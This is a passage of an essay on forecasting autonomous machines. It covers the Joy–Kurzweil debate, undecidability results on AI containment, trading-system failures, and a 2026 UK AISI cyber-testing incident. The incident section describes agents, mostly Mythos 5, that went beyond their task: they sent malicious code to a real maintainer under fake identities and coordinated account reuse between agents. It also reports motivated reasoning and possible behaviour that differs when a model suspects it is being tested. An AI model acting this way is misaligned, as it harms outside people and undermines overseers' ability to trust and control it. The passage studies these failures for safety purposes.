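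Joy answered the claim of inevitability by saying that people can choose. In the Salon interview he called it fatalism to think that nothing can be done, so we should just go faster. He said businesses would be more efficient if they didn't have to help pay for a social safety net, yet most Western societies had decided not to let people starve. The example shows that competition doesn't dictate every policy. But a country can keep a safety net whether or not its neighbours do, whereas a ban on dangerous replicators works only if every capable country joins.

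By 2005 Kurzweil and Joy had found a restriction they could both support. In their column about the 1918 influenza virus, they suggested that scientists could publish particular findings, such as a mutation that might help explain why the virus was so deadly, without publishing its whole genome. Researchers who gave suitable security assurances might still see the rest. This fine-grained relinquishment of information would limit the spread of knowledge, as Joy wanted, while allowing influenza research to continue.

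Kurzweil has kept to this position. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, Kurzweil (2023) explained why he had not signed an open letter calling for a pause on AI more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. He thought this criterion was too vague to be practical, and feared that those who paused would fall far behind those who did not. He wanted to address the signers' worries in "a more tailored way".

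### What the prophets leave out

In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher in social and cultural studies at Berkeley, disputed the forecast itself. They wrote that both enthusiasts and pessimists look at a technology in isolation and overlook the governments, courts, markets and protest movements that will slow it down or redirect it.

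Brown and Duguid's main example was nuclear power. In the 1950s, futurists predicted a small reactor in every home. Environmentalists, regulators, arms-control treaties and frightened neighbours of the plants at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl then greatly slowed the industry. *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), a longer version of their reply, adds that as late as 1974 experts expected about 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, when the actual number was around 100.

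The second example was genetically modified food, which looked unstoppable in early 1999. Within about a year, consumers were boycotting it and the seed company Monsanto had suspended research on sterile seeds. The longer version also covers StarLink, an engineered corn. Aventis CropScience earned less than $1 million from licensing it, but dealing with the grain that StarLink contaminated cost hundreds of millions.

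Brown and Duguid also accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", meaning that they assumed every step after the first was easy. Joy's essay went from a report that a short protein fragment could copy itself to the prospect of a robot species. Brown and Duguid thought that gap was enormous. Nobody had described a detailed route from computer simulations of nanomachines to working ones either. This criticism has held up well for nanotechnology and self-replicating robots.

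Brown and Duguid's argument about robots' minds has held up badly. They wrote that robots' "inability to learn in any significant way" would keep even simple common sense out of reach for a long time, and that computer science was about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's command of language. Engineers now train robots in simulation to walk and handle objects, and chatbots get their command of language from training on large amounts of text. Brown and Duguid also reassured readers that artificial life would not threaten society until it could, among other things, enter a debate or take a class, but chatbots can already debate.

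The longer version also cites a poll of experts at a 2000 conference on humanoid robots. On a scale from zero to five, they rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace people at zero. They answered before machines could learn much, so the poll is no longer good evidence.

None of this affects the claim about social forces, which is about how people behave. A much more capable robot would probably provoke more protest and regulation. But Brown and Duguid didn't emphasise that people turned against nuclear power largely after accidents, and against StarLink after it had got into the food supply. Reactors stay where they are built and farmers can stop planting a crop, whereas Joy was concerned about things that would keep spreading after everyone had decided to stop making them.

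Joy's best answer builds on this point. He told Walker that technology was evolving about a thousand times faster than culture, and that society's ways of making collective decisions could not keep up. He gave no basis for the figure, but his argument doesn't depend on it, because he also held that the breakthrough to uncontrolled self-replication might come suddenly, like the cloning of Dolly the sheep, and that nobody could recall anything that escaped. If he was right, a society that waits for its first accident may learn from it too late to act.

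Brown and Duguid replied to part of this in 2001. They argued that replication always depends on surroundings, so people can fight a replicator by changing its environment. A tropical seaweed that escaped from aquariums was spreading across the Mediterranean sea floor, but it had found a niche with no predators. People, unlike the rival seaweeds, can organise against a replicator, as they have against infectious diseases. Brown and Duguid also argued that the first artificial replicators would be fragile and need a specialised environment. This is a good argument about early machines but a weaker one about machines deliberately designed to be hardy.

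Brown and Duguid also observed that a warning can prevent what it predicts. The economist Thomas Malthus expected population to double every 25 years while food production grew by a fixed amount, so that after two centuries there would be 256 times as many people but only nine times as much food. Instead, the world's population grew about sixfold, and food production kept pace. Brown and Duguid partly credited Malthus, because his alarm had helped to rouse society. But in their longer version, they note that his forecast was also used to justify the harsh British Poor Laws of the nineteenth century, so a false alarm can also do harm.

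This is not a reason to relax, because warnings cannot prevent harm if people ignore them whenever earlier ones have not come true. Brown and Duguid understood this and said that society must act to prove Joy wrong. They wanted new institutions on the scale of those that Americans created to manage atomic energy. They described Joy's remedy as principled scientists refusing to do dangerous work, but he had also asked for international inspections. Joy was closer to them on the need for institutions than either side's rhetoric suggests.

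Karin, who directed an American supercomputing partnership, made a smaller objection. He disagreed with most of Joy's analysis and asked why it singled out genetics, nanotechnology and robotics when computing already raised hard questions, such as whether to implant tracking chips in children. This was a fair question because Joy had treated self-copying software lightly.

### Whether anyone can judge in advance

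Michael Dertouzos, the head of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, doubted that anyone could judge which technologies to give up. In *Not By Reason Alone* (MIT Technology Review, 2000), he recalled that engineers had built time-shared computers in 1963 to spread the cost of a $2 million processor, and that the Pentagon had funded the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, to avoid buying more machines. Both mattered because they let people share information, which had not been the aim. He wrote that people still can't agree whether cars have been good for society, so they can't judge which future technologies to forgo.

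He was equally sceptical about intelligent machines. He argued that faster chips would not become smarter, let alone copy themselves, just as a person doesn't become brighter by moving their arms faster. He proposed waiting to see whether the fears had any basis beyond imagination, and stopping the research if danger became imminent.

Replying in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Kurzweil (2001) agreed with Joy on feasibility and called Dertouzos's scepticism shortsighted. Dertouzos had assumed that self-replication was harder than intelligence, but Kurzweil pointed out that computer viruses copy themselves without being very intelligent. He also argued that people don't have to foresee every use of a technology to see the danger if every college biology laboratory could make a pathogen. He thought most long-range forecasts were too cautious because they assume that progress will continue at its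 present rate rather than accelerate. He expected nanotechnology to achieve self-replication in the 2020s, if not sooner.

Dertouzos answered that nobody knew whether machine intelligence was possible, and that Kurzweil was stating a belief. He added that the ratio of good to evil uses of a technology matches the ratio of good to evil people, which stays fairly constant. That may be true, but it doesn't answer Joy's point that each evil person would be able to do far more harm.

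Each man was right about something. Dertouzos saw no technology on the horizon that would lead to intelligent machines, and Kurzweil's confidence in them now looks better founded. But nanotechnologists have not built the self-replicating machines that Kurzweil expected in the 2020s, with three years of the decade left.

A deeper problem with Dertouzos's position is that if people can't foresee what research will lead to, they can't know that it is safe to continue, any more than they can know that it is dangerous. His rule, to stop when danger is imminent, also requires people to recognise the danger before it arrives. That may be possible with a machine that improves slowly in public view, but it is much less likely with one that begins copying itself after a single unexpected success.

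### Where the three positions disagree

Joy wanted to give up dangerous fields of knowledge. Kurzweil, More, Freitas and Merkle accepted much of the danger but wanted narrow limits and strong defences. Brown, Duguid and Dertouzos doubted the forecast. They disagree on these points:

1. Are the dangerous machines coming? Joy and Kurzweil expected them within a few decades. Brown and Duguid thought the remaining steps were very large, and Dertouzos thought nobody could know.
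2. Will society respond in time? Brown and Duguid expected protest, regulation and new institutions to act as brakes, while Joy thought these worked too slowly. Kurzweil expected the response to become more intense as the threat became more deadly.
3. Can defences stop a runaway replicator? Freitas and Merkle thought so, with enough work. In 2000 Joy thought the defences would fail or be as dangerous as the threat.
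4. Would a ban on a whole field reduce dangerous work, or hide it and leave it to the least responsible people?
5. Could inspectors enforce a ban on particular designs, when permitted machines might differ from forbidden ones only in their software or their supplies?
6. When should people act? Joy wanted limits before the breakthrough, Kurzweil wanted safeguards to develop alongside the technology, and Dertouzos would have waited for evidence of danger.

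## Whether theory rules out forecasting a machine that decides for itself

Kaczynski's statement that nobody could guess how fully autonomous machines would behave runs several questions together. Take a robot that delivers parcels and picks its own routes. A person might try to forecast four things about it:

- its next action (will it turn left at the corner?)
- whether some property will ever hold (will it ever drive onto a railway line?)
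- the final outcome (will the parcel arrive?)
- the frequency of each kind of behaviour (on how many trips in a thousand will it block a pavement?)

Someone who has watched the robot for a month may be confident about the parcel, know roughly how often pavements get blocked, and have no idea about the corner.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from theorems by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave in irreducible and unpredictable ways. The theorems are sound, but they mostly concern whether a property will ever hold, and even that question can be answered in many cases.

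### Why no method can check every program

Turing's theorem is about whether a program ever stops. Running the program settles the matter if it does stop. If it is still going after a year, the wait has told nobody whether it will stop next week or never. Turing proved that no general method can answer the question for every program, and Alonzo Church reached the same result independently. The argument is short:

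1. Suppose someone has written a perfect checker. Given the text of any program and any input, it always finishes, and it correctly prints "stops" or "runs forever".
2. Use the checker to build a second program, Contrary. Contrary takes the text of a program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
3. If the checker prints "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the checker prints "runs forever", Contrary stops.
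4. Now give Contrary its own text. If the checker prints "stops", Contrary runs forever. If the checker prints "runs forever", Contrary stops. The checker is wrong either way, so a perfect checker can't exist.

Computer scientists call this the halting problem. They call a question undecidable when no single method answers every case of it correctly in finite time. Rice's theorem (1953) extends the result from stopping to behaviour in general. If a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others don't, no method can decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it is longer than a hundred lines.

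*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies these results to a machine far more intelligent than any person. For any program T and any input, one can write a program for the machine that first runs T on that input, harmlessly, in its own memory, and then carries out an instruction that harms people. The machine does harm if and only if T stops. A method that could always determine whether a machine's program will do harm could therefore solve the halting problem, so no such method exists. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses the same construction, with any behaviour instead of harm, to prove Rice's theorem.

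Alfonseca and colleagues concluded that nobody could contain a superintelligent machine. They assumed that the machine can run any program, on input as complicated as the state of the world. But an ordinary laptop can also run any program that fits in its memory, and people can still predict what its calculator will do. The ability to run unpredictable programs doesn't by itself make a machine unpredictable, because it may only ever run simple ones.

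The conclusion also depends on a demanding definition of containment, under which the control must block the machine whenever its program would harm people and let it run in every other case. A gatekeeper that instead blocked every program it couldn't prove harmless would stop many harmless programs but let no harmful one through, and neither Turing's theorem nor Rice's rules out such a gatekeeper. Alfonseca and colleagues considered something close to this, the formal verification that engineers use for train scheduling, and rejected it because it works only on restricted classes of programs and inputs. They argued that a machine restricted in that way could not help with epidemics, poverty or climate change, the problems people would build it to solve. They may be right that safety would make the machine less useful, but that doesn't show that safety is impossible.

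### What people can prove about one program

The theorems deny that one method works for every program. They don't stop anyone from knowing about a particular program. This one limits the speed of a wheeled robot, in metres per second:

```
repeat 1,000 times:
    wait up to one second for a requested speed
    if no request arrives, set speed to 0
    else if the request is below 0, set speed to 0
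    else if the request is above 2, set speed to 2
    else set speed to the request
set speed to 0 and stop
```

The program must stop, because it has 1,000 rounds and each waits at most a second. It can never set a speed above 2, because every line that sets the speed sets it to a number from 0 to 2. Neither proof depends on where the requests come from, so the limit would hold even if they came from a machine much cleverer than any person, whose next request nobody could guess. The proofs do assume that this machine can't rewrite the limiter, and they don't show that a robot moving at 2 metres per second is harmless.

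*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposed the same kind of arrangement for a whole AI system. A second program judges each output and replaces any that it rejects with a safe one. This works for any system that is certain to produce its output in finite time, provided somebody can write the judging program. That program is hard to write because harmfulness, unlike speed, is not a number.

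The best evidence of how far people can get with programs that nobody designed to be understood comes from the busy beaver problem, which asks how long a tiny program can run before it stops. In 2016 Alfonseca and colleagues used it to illustrate how hard containment would be, noting that about 40 of the programs with five internal states were still unresolved. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues have since settled all of them in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025). They enumerated 181,385,789 five-state programs and proved which ones stop, using software that checks each step of the reasoning. The longest-running of those that stop takes 47,176,870 steps. No method works for every program, so they wrote many partial ones, each of which handles a large family of programs. None of these methods worked for thirteen programs, which needed individual proofs. One of the thirteen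 settles into a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, so nobody could have discovered the loop by watching the program run.

Telling whether a program will ever stop gets much harder as programs get larger. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 744-state program that runs forever if the Riemann hypothesis is true and stops if it is false. Mathematicians did not know which it would do until the hypothesis was proved in November 2026. Two independent groups had confirmed the proof by the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, so the program never stops. A program with 748 states can be written to stop only if the standard axioms of mathematics contradict one another. If the axioms are consistent, no proof from them can show that this program runs forever.

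An engineer has no reason to put such a program in a robot. Engineers can choose designs they know how to analyse, and for hand-written controllers they often do. But a trained neural network is found by a search process, and nobody picks it for being easy to analyse. In that respect it is more like the thirteen hard-to-analyse programs than the speed limiter.

Every fixed checker fails on some program, as *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) shows with a variant of Contrary. This variant runs the checker on the program's own text, misbehaves if the checker reports good behaviour, and behaves well otherwise. If the checker never makes a false report, it can't report good behaviour here, so the program behaves well. A person can follow this proof, and a different checker may be able to report its conclusion, but this checker never can.

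Real machines have finite memory, so the halting problem doesn't strictly apply to them, but checking everything they might do can still take far too long. A single pass through an ordinary neural network always finishes, and in principle someone could check it on every possible input. Yet even a 100-bit input has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible values, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years.

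*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows that safety becomes undecidable again when engineers put the network in a loop and let it use a computer. It also shows that any method of predicting which of these agents are unsafe will always be wrong about at least one of them. If the agent's memory and running time are limited, the question becomes decidable, but it is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. No known method solves all such problems quickly. These results describe the worst case, and a particular agent may be easy to check. The paper's finding about groups matters more in practice for self-replicating machines. Agents that are safe on their own can behave unsafely together, so a proof about the first machine doesn't automatically cover a million copies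 that interact.

### Processes with no shortcut

An astronomer can calculate where a planet will be in a hundred years without working through every day in between. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued that many processes allow no such shortcut, which he called computational irreducibility. To find out what such a process does at step one million, you have to carry out all million steps. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives this as one reason why nobody can predict what complex programs will do without running them.

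Even if a robot's software is irreducible, people can run it to see what it does. The owner of a delivery robot can copy its software and run the copy in a simulated street before the real robot sets out, on a faster computer if necessary. The owner can't copy the real street, with its dogs and roadworks, and this is a bigger obstacle than irreducibility. Yampolskiy also quotes a finding by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who studied grids of cells that change according to fixed rules. They found that some irreducible systems become predictable, and even reducible, to an observer who ignores the fine detail and follows only the large-scale pattern.

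Chaos, or sensitivity to initial conditions, is another obstacle to exact forecasts. One example is the sequence made by starting with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replacing it with 4x(1 − x). A small error in the starting number roughly doubles at each step, so two sequences that begin one ten-billionth apart are unrelated after about 35 steps. Nobody who has measured x to ten decimal places can predict the hundredth value. Yet the long-run frequency of values in a given range is known exactly. From almost every starting point, one third of the values in a long sequence fall below 0.25.

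This works because the rule never changes. A machine that learns changes its own rule, and a robot that moves from a warehouse to a street meets situations that its record doesn't cover. In both cases, past frequencies can mislead. Frequencies are also poor evidence about rare events. If a robot completes 1,000 independent trial runs without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. At that rate, one robot making one run would probably do no harm, but a million copies making one run each would have about 3,000 accidents.

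### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Chess shows how a person can forecast the result of decisions without being able to forecast the decisions. Players have Elo ratings, which are calculated from their past results. The gap between two ratings gives the stronger player's expected score per game, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½. For a gap of 800 points, the expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−800/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.01) ≈ 0.99

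So the stronger player should score about 99 points from 100 games, but the moves are much harder to predict. A spectator who could guess each of the stronger player's moves with 90 per cent accuracy, which would be remarkable, would have about a 1.5 per cent chance (0.9⁴⁰) of guessing all forty in a game. At 50 per cent accuracy, the chance would be about one in a trillion.

Yampolskiy points out that the people who built Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, didn't know what it would play on a given turn, only that it would try to win. He quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who calls this a "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes." The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who had met the problem in his own writing, said that science-fiction writers who tried to write about minds greater than their own "felt an opaque wall across the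 future."

Yampolskiy offers a proof that nobody can accurately predict a superintelligent machine's decisions. If a person could predict them, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the machine. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligent machine as more intelligent than any person.

The proof supports only the claim that nobody can predict all of a smarter machine's decisions by unaided thought. Some decisions are easy to predict however clever the decision-maker is, such as a chess player's move when there is only one legal way out of check. A person can also predict a chess program's moves exactly by running a second copy of it with the same settings, without becoming a better player. Yampolskiy himself accepts that statistical forecasts can do better than chance.

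A player's skill makes the result of a game predictable only to someone who knows the player's goal. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the stronger player has secretly decided to lose. That player's expected score falls from 0.99 to about 0.69, although the player is as skilful as before. A spectator who has no idea what the player wants can still tell from the rating that the player is good at getting it, but can't use that to predict the result.

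Chess also makes forecasting the outcome look more useful than it would be for a robot, because the moves that win a game don't matter to anyone outside it, whereas a robot's moves have consequences of their own. Yampolskiy argues that most of the many ways to reach any goal are unsafe or have bad side effects. The delivery robot's owner might correctly forecast that the parcel will arrive but not that the robot will cut across a railway line to deliver it.

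Some forecasts are possible even when a machine's goals are unknown. Yampolskiy collects several replies to Vinge. Michael Nielsen, a physicist, wrote that people can at least exclude what the laws of physics forbid. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected that people could partly predict competing machines by assuming they are economically rational. Moravec's forecast about prices requires the same assumption. Contributors to Arbital, a website about AI theory, imagined finding a giant alien machine. People could tell from its pipes and superconducting cables that it moved energy efficiently, even if they couldn't tell what the energy was for.

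Many different goals require the same means. Any machine that copies itself, for example, needs materials and energy, whatever else it is trying to do. People could therefore predict that it would take these from somewhere, even if they knew nothing about its goal.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

The argument over what machines might do on their own is forty years older than Joy's essay. Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), published in *Science*, attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. His evidence was a checkers program at IBM that learned from the games it played and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the person who had programmed it.

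Wiener allowed that people might in principle come to understand every element of such a machine's behaviour, but he worried that they would do so too late. They might find out what a fast machine was doing only after it had done it, just as a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall however well he understands cars. One of his examples was a bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, that bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

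His practical conclusion, quoted in *The Virtuous Machine* (2018), was that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His example was a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win under those rules and destroy the country.

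Arthur Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* four months later. Samuel worked at IBM and had written a checkers program that learned from its own wins and losses and began beating him early on, according to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*. He still held that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules that the programmer specified. He kept to this view. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology neither a myth nor a threat to man, and Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of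 automation and that his fears had proved largely unjustified.

Samuel was right that a learning machine contains no magic. People supply a learning procedure, a way of scoring the results and some of the examples, and the machine's later behaviour follows from these and from whatever it meets in the world. But that doesn't mean people know what the machine will do. Somebody wrote the rule 4x(1 − x), which is a single line of arithmetic, yet nobody can tell just by looking at it what value it will give after a hundred repetitions. Samuel's own program shows this better than Wiener's argument did, because it beat him even though every move it made followed from rules he had written.

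His claim about intentions fits a program whose author wrote down the goal, but it fits a trained neural network less well. Training rewards behaviour, and more than one goal may produce the rewarded behaviour. Melo and colleagues describe how a large model might do what its makers want during training, then pursue a different objective once it is in use. Nobody would have specified that objective or derived it from a specified one. A forecaster who relied on the makers' stated purpose would then be assuming the model's goal, just as the spectator assumes that the chess player wants to win.

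Wiener's warning about speed applies to any machine that acts faster than people can check, whether or not it learns. If a machine takes 1,000 actions a second and its supervisor needs ten seconds to notice a fault and press the button, the machine will take 10,000 more actions in that time. Designers can avoid this by making the machine wait for approval before any irreversible action, but then it is no longer fully autonomous. However, the warning is about correcting a machine while it runs, and a forecast made beforehand doesn't have to keep up with the machine. The bottle factory's owner could have calculated in advance how many bottles six months of maximum output would produce.

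Samuel's 1981 verdict was also premature. In the same comments, he noted that computers had mainly been used to store and process information, and that the automatic factory Wiener had imagined did not yet fully exist. Twenty years of using computers for payrolls and databases therefore could not test a warning about machines that learn and act without waiting for people.

### The form of the claim that survives

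People can predict some of what a fully autonomous machine would do. They can rule out what physics forbids, prove limits on particular designs, and measure how often a machine takes a given action. The statement that nobody can guess how such machines would behave is therefore false if taken literally. It is true, but less alarming, that nobody can list in advance every action of a machine more capable than they are, just as a chess spectator can't list in advance every move of a stronger player.

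Kaczynski's claim is closest to right when nobody has been able to determine the machines' goals, the machines work in circumstances unlike those in which people have observed them, and they have no limits that people can verify. People could then forecast little beyond the machines' need for energy and materials. No theorem shows that these conditions must hold for a machine that makes all its own decisions. But if such a machine keeps learning, its goals and circumstances can both change after people last check them, and nobody will then be able to reverse its decisions.

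## How well the behaviour of real autonomous systems has been forecast

Trading programs have made decisions without anyone's approval for decades, and they have repeatedly done things nobody expected. The best-known case is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. At 2.32 that afternoon, an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume in those contracts, regardless of price or time.

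High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the contracts and soon began passing them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. This trading counted as volume, so the selling program sold faster. The price fell by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover. By then the disruption had spread to individual shares. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from those moments earlier, some at a penny and some at $100,000.

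The seller could easily have forecast its own program's behaviour, since selling 9 per cent of volume is a simple rule, but it could not have told from that rule how other programs would inflate the volume. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell a similar quantity, partly by hand, whereas this sale took about twenty minutes. People still dispute how much the sale mattered. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the market that day through large orders he meant to cancel, and he later pleaded guilty. The crash therefore shows more clearly that trading programs can amplify a shock than who caused it.

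Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 through errors in its own trading system. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight had written new code for sending orders to the market, which reused a switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg. Knight had not used Power Peg since 2003. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers, so when trading opened, the switch turned on Power Peg on that server. Power Peg kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled, because in 2005 Knight had moved the code that tracked how much of each order was filled and had never retested the function.

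The system made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight's engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, but this started Power Peg on those servers too. Before the market opened, the firm's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

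Knight's system did only what people had programmed it to do, which fits Arthur Samuel's view of machines, but the case fits Norbert Wiener's warning about speed at least as well. Anyone who had tested the old function or checked the eighth server could have predicted the fault, but nobody did either until the firm was already losing money.

### A test that reached real people

AI agents are harder to forecast from their instructions because they choose their own steps. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, was comparing two simulated computer networks. It asked agents to find a protected piece of data. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block help with cyberattacks.

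In ten of those runs, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it thought that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

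AISI had not foreseen this. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admitted that it had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had also not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it was unclear whether models with alignment training (training meant to make a model act as its developers intend) needed this instruction. The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security staff found it on 28 July, and only because they noticed odd traffic leaving a test machine.

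The test was partly at fault, because in a number of runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the task. AISI suspects that models are more likely to overstep when a task is nearly impossible. But this can't be the whole explanation, since in some runs the agent overstepped even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

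Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21 per cent. If the runs had been independent, the true rate under those conditions could plausibly have been from about 11 to 35 per cent. But they were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

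### Replaying the decision

After the incident, researchers at AISI tested whether Mythos 5 had attacked because it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. On long tasks, an agent's history eventually becomes too long for the model to read, so software replaces it with a summary and the agent continues from there. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before the attack, edited what it said about the maintainer, and let the model continue with simulated tools that could not reach the internet. They also asked the model directly whether an attack would harm anyone.

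The researchers made up to 16 edits, each stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, or that the agent was on the real internet. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run they observed, even with all 16 edits. Adding a section that told it not to attack worked much better, but it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

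Asking Mythos 5 about an attack was a very poor way to forecast whether it would carry one out, but watching what it did was a good way. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the transcript from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. Anyone who had run those replays beforehand would have expected the attack, but AISI had not thought to test that situation.

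Järviniemi and colleagues also looked at how Mythos 5 justified itself. It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. A human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file, so it is not evidence either way. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid inference, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to continue. They call this motivated reasoning and think the most likely motive is finishing the task, though they hold this explanation tentatively and had no access to the details of its training. If they are right, forecasters can expect such a model to resolve doubts in favour of continuing.

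They then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios, each with a cyber task and an outside party that the model had no legitimate reason to attack. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning for not doing so in the other runs.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
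|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

The two zeros have different explanations. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to be difficult, so it might attack if the task were easier or it were more capable. Opus 5.5 gave a better reason, but it and Anthropic's other newer models also suspected far more often that their conduct was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether those models had become better behaved or better at recognising tests. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in only 2 per cent of its runs,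 which makes its bad result more credible than the others' good ones. GPT-6 Astra's 32 per cent is also difficult to interpret, because in 89 per cent of its runs it stated that its tools were returning made-up results.

### Rare overall, common in the wrong situation

Mythos 5 overstepped in a fifth of AISI's runs, but severe incidents are extremely rare across all the activity of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in cyber tests where the model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases in a search of about 141,000 transcripts, and later found the fourth in a set of transcripts it had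 missed. It widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

Four in 481 million is less than one in 100 million, but most of those transcripts are weak evidence of what Claude would do if it could break into someone's computer. The first stage of the wider search looked for signs of internet access and passed only 9.2 million transcripts on for closer review, and a model can't break into a computer it can't reach.

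Forecasters need to know how often a system misbehaves when it has the opportunity, which requires knowing in advance what an opportunity looks like. The same model can therefore look almost perfectly safe in one count and alarming in another. The replays showed that a model's behaviour is fairly consistent in a given situation. It is harder to foresee the situations, and people who run millions of agents will meet many that no tester thought of.

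### Robots outside their training conditions

Robots run by language models have mostly failed in less dramatic ways. In *Butter-Bench* (2025), researchers at the company Andon Labs had language models control a robot vacuum cleaner on household errands such as fetching butter. The best model completed 40 per cent of the tasks, while people controlling the same robot averaged 95 per cent. The models did worst at planning movements over several steps and at understanding what the people around them needed. Newer models may well do better, but these failures show that a model that can answer hard questions about a room can't necessarily find its way around it.

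Robot arms often run on a different kind of model, which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei and colleagues (2025) took models that succeeded about 95 per cent of the time on a standard set of simulated tasks and changed the conditions slightly. Success fell below 30 per cent when they moved the camera or altered the arm's starting position. Changing the wording of the instruction made little difference, and further tests suggested that the models tended to ignore the instruction altogether. They had apparently learned which movements usually worked in familiar scenes. The 95 per cent success rate was therefore a poor forecast of how they would perform once the camera or the arm's starting position had changed.

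A robot can also apply a sensible rule to an event its designers didn't have in mind. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. According to Cruise's recall notice, the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact, after which the car was supposed to clear the road. Pulling over is reasonable after most side impacts. Cruise could have accurately estimated how often its cars would pull over after a collision and still not have foreseen this accident.

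### Forecasts of ability

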